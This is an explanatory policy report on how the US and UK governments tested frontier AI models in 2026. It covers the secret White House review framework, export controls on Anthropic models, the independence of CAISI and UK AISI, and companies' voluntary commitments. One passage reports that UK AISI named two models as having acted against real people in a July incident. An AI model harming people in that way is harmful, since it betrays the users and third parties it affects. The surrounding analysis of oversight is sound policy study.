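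Smaller developers complained that they could not tell what was in the rules. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms outside the briefing might not submit models because they knew too little about the process. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Other people thought the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Both could be true for different companies. A company selling to hospitals might lose customers who want an approved product, while a start-up racing to release a model would be glad to avoid a month of review.

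Londoño (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the secrecy defeats the purpose of testing, because the public wants a second opinion on a company's safety claims and can't use one it never hears. People may suspect political favours when the government clears a model, or a grudge when it blocks one. Londoño accepted that officials should keep some details classified but saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. He also asked whether a company whose false safety claim had passed a review would still be liable for the damage, a question the order leaves open.

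Adam Thierer of R Street, another free-market think tank, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found the secrecy "baffling". Objections came both from people who want more regulation and from people who want less. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations on the left and right signed a letter asking Trump to publish the framework. In the letter, dated 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories thanked the administration for its efforts on AI and said the framework "must be public".

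Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August. They were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, according to Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They wanted a public framework backed by statute and asked for a reply within 30 days, as MeriTalk reported. They also argued that sudden, unexplained restrictions could push customers towards China. Their example, quoted in CyberScoop, was a Chinese AI company on a US trade blacklist whose share price nearly doubled while Anthropic's models were under controls. This does not show that the controls caused the rise, because share prices move for many reasons. Representative Lori Trahan, also a Democrat, thought oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

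Republican Senator Ted Budd also had concerns. In a June letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its findings where possible, because researchers and businesses learn from them.

Some critics went to court to get the framework's text. Protect Democracy sent four Freedom of Information Act requests in August and sued on 1 September, after three weeks without receiving any records. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argued that the framework appears to be unclassified because officials had disclosed it to private companies. Protect Democracy wanted the records by the end of September, while Congress and California's legislature were still debating AI laws.

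The White House science office answered within two weeks with 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described as almost completely blacked out. He learned little more than the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

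### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Before officials finished the framework, the administration had already restricted access to two AI models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Protect Democracy's lawyers say the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

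The document was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. Commerce has often sent such letters to American firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department doesn't publish them.

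Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

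Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the software, was not an export, and this was how customers used Fable. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A regulation about the spies of particular countries was also an odd basis for a rule that covered people with no connection to spying or to those countries.

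Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Commerce lifted the controls about a week after Legion filed its complaint, so a court may never decide whether the department had the authority to impose them.

The government cited a weakness in the models' cyber safeguards, but it published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Mayer Brown's lawyers saw a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do. If Anthropic was right about other models, though, the government should have explained why it restricted only one company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

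A second reason for suspicion was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which dated from February, when the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on some military uses of its models, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action. No public evidence proves that the dispute caused the export controls, but because the reasons for the controls were secret, outsiders could not rule it out.

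Transformer's account of CAISI's role makes the decision look more political than technical. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but the centre's findings apparently had little influence on the outcome. Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the president's chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders had more influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

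On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version for ordinary customers, remained unavailable. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had made commitments to the department. Commerce kept the right to reimpose them. The controls had also harmed the government, because parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

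### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was negotiating. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit the release while they worked on the framework, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce sent no letter, and there was no public order.

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, publicly called this "bad news" and wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day.

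A request delayed the general release by 13 days, though OpenAI was free to refuse it. OpenAI said publicly that a limited launch was the best route to a wide one, but it very likely also had in mind what Anthropic had gone through for two weeks. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a liberal think tank, argues that the controls worked as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by a think tank on the right on the day of the limited launch, similarly calls the scheme a de facto involuntary licensing regime.

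### Reviews since then

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The framework was not finished, so this early access was a private arrangement, like CAISI's testing under its own agreements.

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest known case of a review since the framework was completed. Altman confirmed that the administration had examined the model before its expected release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He said the process was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", and called it productive. Astra was an obvious candidate for review because it was the first model OpenAI had placed in its own "critical" category for hacking ability. The public does not know how long officials had the model, what they tested, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

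In late September OpenAI decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI presented this as its own decision. A company that holds back one model on its own judgement may also submit others for review willingly, so fear of the Commerce Department may not explain every review.

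The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not say whether any of them had provided an unreleased model. He may have meant access for the NSA's own work as well as for testing, since the agency uses these models for both. The agency that decides whether a developer's model is dangerous may also be a customer for the model's dangerous abilities.

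### How much choice a developer has

Critics who call this licensing are right that companies face pressure, but the term is too strong. Under a licensing system, everyone in the industry must apply and the authority can refuse, whereas a developer can still launch under the framework without telling anybody. The Center for American Progress also writes that the administration is "punishing companies for not complying with its requests". That fairly describes one side's view of the Pentagon dispute, but no company is publicly known to have suffered for refusing a pre-release review. When Commerce restricted Fable and Mythos, it was over a reported weakness, and Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI.

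This is also awkward for the administration, because letting the government test its models gives a company little protection if it can still lose them at 90 minutes' notice. The order promises no immunity to developers whose models have been reviewed, and it leaves the export powers unchanged. A developer that declines testing might wonder whether it will get a letter, but one that accepts has shown officials what they might want to restrict.

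In some ways a developer would be better off under a formal licensing system, because it would know the standard in advance, get a decision with reasons, and be able to appeal. The administration has kept the freedom to act quickly, which has some value when a model can find thousands of unknown flaws in software. But it has given up the rules that would let a company tell a safety decision from a political one.

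The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review under the voluntary framework if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review period is too short. Because the framework is secret, the public would probably not find out about any of this unless the company disclosed it. The White House Accord of September does not solve this problem, since it concerns companies' internal controls and auditors.

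The pressure also works only on companies that care about their standing with the US government. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on developers who want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to federal agencies or need their goodwill. Moonshot and Alibaba, whose open models were among those that worried officials most that summer, have no comparable reason to submit anything.

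## Can a government tester stay independent of the companies it relies on?

A government tester can be only partly independent of the companies it relies on, and in 2026 the American tester, CAISI, was less independent than the British one, UK AISI. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs developers to pay for its tests, but both need a developer's permission to test an unreleased closed model. The biggest difference between them comes from politicians. The Trump administration removed CAISI's director after four days, stopped the centre from publishing its assessments and drew its staff closer to the White House, while UK AISI kept publishing.

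### Five things to check

A tester is independent if it can choose what to test, report what it finds, and keep its people and budget when somebody powerful dislikes the result. Outsiders can check five parts of this. In early December 2026 the two bodies compared as follows:

| Part | What to check | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Does public money cover the tests, and is there enough of it? | Partial: public money, but only $10 million a year plus a loan | Strong: £60 million a year planned to 2030, and £120 million more promised |
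| Staff | Do experts and leaders stay, and do they have nothing to gain from the result? | Weak: three heads between April and July 2026, and no permanent one since | Partial: roughly 100 staff, with many recruits from developers |
| Access | Can the tester get a model if the company says no? | Weak: only after release | Weak: only after release |
| Publication | Can the tester publish a bad result? | Weak since June 2026 | Fairly strong, though it often leaves out models' names |
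| Protection from politicians | Can ministers or the White House silence or replace the tester? | Weak: they did both | Weak on paper, better in practice |

### Money

Reports differ on how much more money the British institute has. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer wrote that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. Both can be right, because Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI in 2026. That includes the $10 million Congress appropriates each year and half of a $10 million loan that CAISI gets over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' computer systems.

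The British figure also varies. DSIT, the ministry that houses UK AISI, planned to give the institute £66 million for the financial year to March 2026 and £60 million for each of the next four (DSIT, 2025). These are about $89 million and $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The first is almost six times $15 million, and the second is eight times $10 million.

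In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). With the £240 million already planned for the four years to 2030, the total is £360 million. If the new money covers the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have about £100 million a year, 13 times what Congress gives CAISI.

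A small budget makes a tester more dependent on companies, even if none of the money comes from them. A centre that can't afford enough computing power or specialists has to accept more of what the developer offers, including the developer's own test results.

AI companies help pay for the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that UK AISI created for research into making AI systems act as intended. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant, about a fifth of the total. The Alignment Project also lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its backers. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the fund supports some 60 projects. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer OpenAI's grant. None of this money pays for tests, but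 UK AISI would lose about a fifth of the fund if OpenAI took offence and withdrew.

The British government will depend more heavily on companies for its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI. The government is putting in £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but ministers who have accepted them may find it harder to challenge either firm.

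OpenAI has also lobbied for CAISI. It called for a stronger CAISI in early June 2026, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. OpenAI has plausible reasons to want this that have nothing to do with capture. A competent federal tester could spare it from conflicting demands by different agencies, and customers may trust a model more if the government has tested it. A larger appropriation would also make CAISI less dependent on favours from developers. But a small centre could come to count on OpenAI's support in Congress and hesitate to criticise its models. Outsiders could learn something by watching whether OpenAI still wants a bigger budget for CAISI after the centre publishes a damaging report about an OpenAI model, though for now CAISI can't publish such a report.

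### Staff

Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a developer or could get a job at one. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer reports that CAISI has less than a third as many staff as UK AISI, which would mean about 30 people, so the centre could lose much of its expertise if a few people left.

People also leave government to work for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. Neither move shows that anyone was lenient with a company while in office. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to avoid embarrassing it now, and nobody can see whether that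 affects the testing.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Burns moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware, but lost the position after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

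The dispute with Anthropic looks like a better explanation for Burns's removal than a conflict of interest. Concern about a conflict would have been reasonable, since he would have overseen tests of models made by his former colleagues and their competitors. But federal ethics rules generally keep officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, so a deputy could have handled Anthropic for a while. The administration also kept Christiano, who had worked for Anthropic's main rival.

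Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for federal agencies, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still hadn't by early November.

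Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the White House had ousted both men (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). There is good evidence that the White House pushed out Burns, but much less that it pushed out Fall.

### Access

Neither the UK nor the US government can make a developer hand over an unreleased model. UK AISI's access also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. CAISI, the US tester, doesn't have that problem, but outsiders know little about the terms of its access. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell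 whether a company may veto a publication or end a test early.

A tester that depends on companies for access could go easier on those that cooperate. CAISI's published record is consistent with this. Before the halt, it published critical reports on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. These models are open-weight, so CAISI could test them without asking the company for access. But studying Chinese models was also part of CAISI's assignment under the administration's AI Action Plan, which explains this record just as well.

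UK AISI's experience is some evidence that a tester can stay independent. In its report on the July incident, it named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the models that had acted against real people. Anthropic then helped investigate further, and within three months the institute was testing new models again. UK AISI has some protection as long as the public knows that it tests a company's models, because a company that cut it off after a bad result would invite questions about what it was hiding.

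Transformer also noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less, its findings may have been classified, or the companies may have chosen not to include them.

### The tests that Scale AI builds

CAISI relies on industry for some of the tests themselves. In February 2025 it signed an agreement with Scale AI for joint research and development. The first result was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the idea for the partnership came out of the company's dealings with CAISI, that the government chose chemistry as the subject, and that it must make the policy decisions.

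Four months after the agreement, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale and hired Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's AI work. Google, then Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to move its business elsewhere. Meta builds frontier models, so a company it half owns is now helping to write the government's tests for Meta's competitors and possibly for Meta.

There is no sign that Meta influenced DualChem. Most models did badly on it, and Scale's finding that they answer questions they have recognised as dangerous is unwelcome to the whole industry. The weak point is that Scale holds the questions and keeps them private, so outsiders can't check whether they are fair. If a Meta engineer saw them, Meta's next model could score well without being any safer. CAISI could reduce the risk by keeping the questions on its own computers, running the tests itself and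 asking chemists with no ties to Scale to review a sample.

Fenkell said Scale could repeat the process in any field the government cares about, to give it a "true governmentwide testing capacity". That would be useful to CAISI, which has about 30 people, but it would also make the agency dependent on a supplier that sells to the developers whose models CAISI tests.

### Publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, the order came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing and share its results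 inside the government.

The halt was partial. In July NIST posted the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, and in the autumn CAISI worked on the incident practices and the draft on uplift. But CAISI stopped publishing its own reports on particular models, the publications most likely to embarrass a company, and had not resumed by November.

There are serious arguments for keeping test findings secret. If a tester publicly ranked models by hacking skill, criminals would know which one to try first. A developer may be more open with a tester that keeps its findings private. A detailed report that drew on classified knowledge could also reveal what the government knows.

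These are better arguments for leaving things out of a report than for cancelling it. UK AISI published Mythos Preview's success rates within a week of the announcement without explaining how to carry out the attacks. The argument from cooperation also fails for open-weight models, because CAISI doesn't need their developers' help. Businesses that use DeepSeek can protect themselves only if they know about its weaknesses. Senator Budd, a Republican, mentioned this benefit of CAISI's earlier reports in his June letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

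Khanna, from the other party, objected for a different reason. The AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's views and censor what it censors. He wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped releasing such findings, and asked whether it would still run those tests. He also asked the department to justify the halt and the deleted web page, and to reply by 1 September.

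A company can also benefit from CAISI's silence without having asked for it. If CAISI finds that a popular model has weak safeguards and can't say so publicly, the developer avoids embarrassment and its customers keep using the model.

### Protection from politicians

Cairncross already had a formal reason to be involved in CAISI's work when he helped to order the halt. In about April, Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press reported,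 citing two former officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

Some people see an advantage in this, since the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. Independence also does little for the public if nobody with power reads the results. The events of June support this view, because CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. A tester involved in that decision might have told officials whether other companies' models had the same weakness, as Anthropic claimed.

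But the White House is not a neutral place to put a tester. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross had clashed with Treasury Secretary Bessent, and that Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, had continued David Sacks's industry-friendly approach. Staff who report to one side in such a dispute may feel pressure to produce findings that help it. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice added that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

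UK AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. It is part of a ministry, and ministers can change its work. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It is also close to Downing Street. Until the end of September 2026 Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair, and the government planned to appoint a new adviser.

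This closeness has given the institute influence. On 30 November, its two directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day.

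No developer would have welcomed that letter, so it is evidence of independence from companies. It is weaker evidence of independence from ministers, because Burnham himself asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and it supported his case for an international agreement on AI in 2027. The institute's frank report on its own failure in July is better evidence, because the government that runs the institute can't have welcomed it. Nobody has yet seen what happens when UK AISI wants to publish something that a minister is determined to keep quiet.

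### How the aviation regulator relied on Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers do part of its certification work. Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, acted as the agency's representatives and checked that designs met federal rules. The FAA relies on manufacturers this way because it can't hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner itself, and because the maker's engineers know the aircraft best.

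In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority investigated for 18 months and, in its final report in September 2020, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

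The committee found that the delegation created conflicts of interest. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the representatives who responded reported possible undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

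Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and can fine managers who interfere with these employees. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. For new critical systems, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the work. An expert panel that the law created reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against these employees less likely but still possible.

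The comparison with AI testing has limits. The FAA delegated part of its power over aircraft, which it can refuse to certify or later ground, whereas CAISI and UK AISI have no such power. Their staff also work for the government, and Scale's chemists don't make official findings on CAISI's behalf. The EU's Code of Practice, which leaves much of the testing to developers, is closer to the FAA's arrangement with Boeing. The FAA also had detailed design standards to apply, while scientists still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. After a crash, independent investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders, but a model's contribution to a fraud or a cyberattack may never be discovered.

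The information problem does carry over from aviation to AI. Boeing's engineers had the simulator result and the regulator didn't. An AI developer likewise knows things from its own tests that a government team with two weeks' access may miss. More outside testing would not fully solve this, so Congress also required aircraft manufacturers to disclose what they know.

### Two threats that need different remedies

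Industry captures a tester when the tester starts to avoid findings that would hurt the companies. Politicians control it when they decide what it may find or say for reasons other than the evidence. Either could explain why a report was never published. CAISI might have wanted to keep its access to the next model, or the White House might have wanted to protect a company or punish its rival. But the contents might also have been truly dangerous to publish.

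To guard against capture by the companies it tests, a government can pay for its own computers and experts, publish the terms of its access agreements, keep staff away from their former employers' models for a time, and restrict them from moving straight to a company they have tested. It can also use several suppliers to build its tests, so that no single supplier, or developer that owns part of one, has too much influence.

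Those measures would not have saved Burns's job or prevented the June halt. Protecting a tester from politicians requires limiting what its superiors can do, for example through a permanent legal basis, a budget that a minister can't cut mid-year, and a duty to report to the legislature. Several bills in Congress would give CAISI some of these protections.

A fixed term may protect the director less than expected in the United States, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has struck down limits on the president's power to fire the single heads of two agencies, the consumer finance bureau and the housing finance regulator. The court might treat the head of a small testing centre differently, but Congress could avoid the question by protecting the reports instead. It could require CAISI to publish a summary of each test by a set date, and require officials to give congressional committees written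 reasons for anything they withhold. A new director or an unhappy White House would then have to break the law to hide a result.

One remedy can also weaken another. If Congress made CAISI more independent of the White House, it would have fewer allies in government and might rely more on the companies for support. If the White House took full control to keep the industry out, companies could lobby the White House instead, as they did through Sacks in May 2026, when Trump called off the first version of his testing order.

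## Do companies keep the promises they make to governments?

Companies keep some of their promises to governments. They usually keep those that are cheap or help sell a product, such as describing what a new model can do. They are less reliable when a promise would cost money, delay a launch or let outsiders look inside the company. Companies made the first set of promises to the White House in 2023, and researchers found public evidence that the average company had done about half of what it agreed to. Companies may have done more in private, because most of the promises didn't require them to report what they did and nobody had the job of checking.

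Whether companies keep these promises matters most in Britain and the United States, where the promises largely take the place of a law and governments rely on them to test models before release.

### What companies promised before the Accord

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups the commitments under safety, security and public trust.

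On safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. On security, they promised to guard the weights of unreleased models and reward people who report flaws. On trust, they promised to label AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect.

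At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out when a danger would become intolerable, how the company would detect a model approaching that point, and how it would respond. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that point. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the 2026 Accord contains a promise this strong.

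The Seoul signatories also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They promised to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models, so a company could keep that promise by reporting that no outsider had taken part.

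The commitments companies made at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 are much milder. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that companies will work together to produce evidence about how people use AI, to help officials make policy. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said they would do this through "anonymised and aggregated insights", according to the news agency ANI. The companies also promised to work on testing models in more languages and local settings. The signatories included frontier developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam and Soket, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

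Fortune (2026) called these two promises safety commitments, but neither commits a company to looking for dangerous abilities or holding a model back. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, 2026) describes how the summits had moved from the extreme risks discussed at Bletchley Park to AI's real-world effects. Officials want to know how AI is changing jobs, and only the developers can see what people ask their chatbots, so the promise to share usage data could still be valuable. Nobody seems to have published a check on whether the companies have delivered the data.

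### What the study of the 2023 promises found

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the original text. One question is whether a company gives access to its model weights only to staff who need it. The team answered the questions using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 16 companies separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

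The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 questions, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The weakest of the eight areas was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average score there as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because Palantir gets a zero in the text but full marks in a table. The area ranks last with either average.

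Some of the good scores mean less than they seem. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made sound and images, but half of them made no such products and mostly got the points automatically. All 16 got credit for joining a forum that shares information, because they all belonged to NIST's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for giving the government non-public information, which they did through their testing agreements with the American institute.

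All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

The study measures what companies disclose, which can differ a lot from what they do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company that never described its excellent security would score zero for it, though it might have good reasons for not describing it. Scores can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

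An earlier check by MIT Technology Review suggests that the method affects the findings. Its reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, the magazine found some progress on cybersecurity and on guarding against insiders, the area where Wang and colleagues found the least. Companies may have been more willing to tell a reporter about their security than to document it. Both checks found weaknesses in how companies dealt with outsiders who report flaws.

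The 53% figure could therefore understate or overstate how well the companies kept their promises. It is a better measure of how much an interested citizen could find out about whether they did. Because the White House had presented the promises as a way to earn public trust, saying nothing was itself a failure.

It is also hard to tell whether the promises changed anything, because a company can promise what it was going to do anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Early signatories also did better than late ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to how the early signatories already worked.

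The change of president in January 2025 removed what pressure there was on companies to keep their promises. In late 2024, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises to Biden under Trump. Only some, including Inflection, said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump revoked Biden's AI order but never cancelled the promises, so they still stand, though nobody in government is asking about them.

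### Seoul and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies that had published one by December 2025. Ten of them were among the 16 companies that first made the promise at Seoul. The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) were missing from the list ten months after the deadline. The Seoul promise doesn't explain all of the frameworks, because several companies had begun publishing them in September 2023, before the summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

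Having a framework is also much easier than following it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has held back a model as it promised unless the company says so, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

Companies have sometimes kept their promises late. When the Seoul summit opened, three of the four leading developers had not provided the early access to models they had promised at Bletchley Park six months earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute that August, and such access has since become routine.

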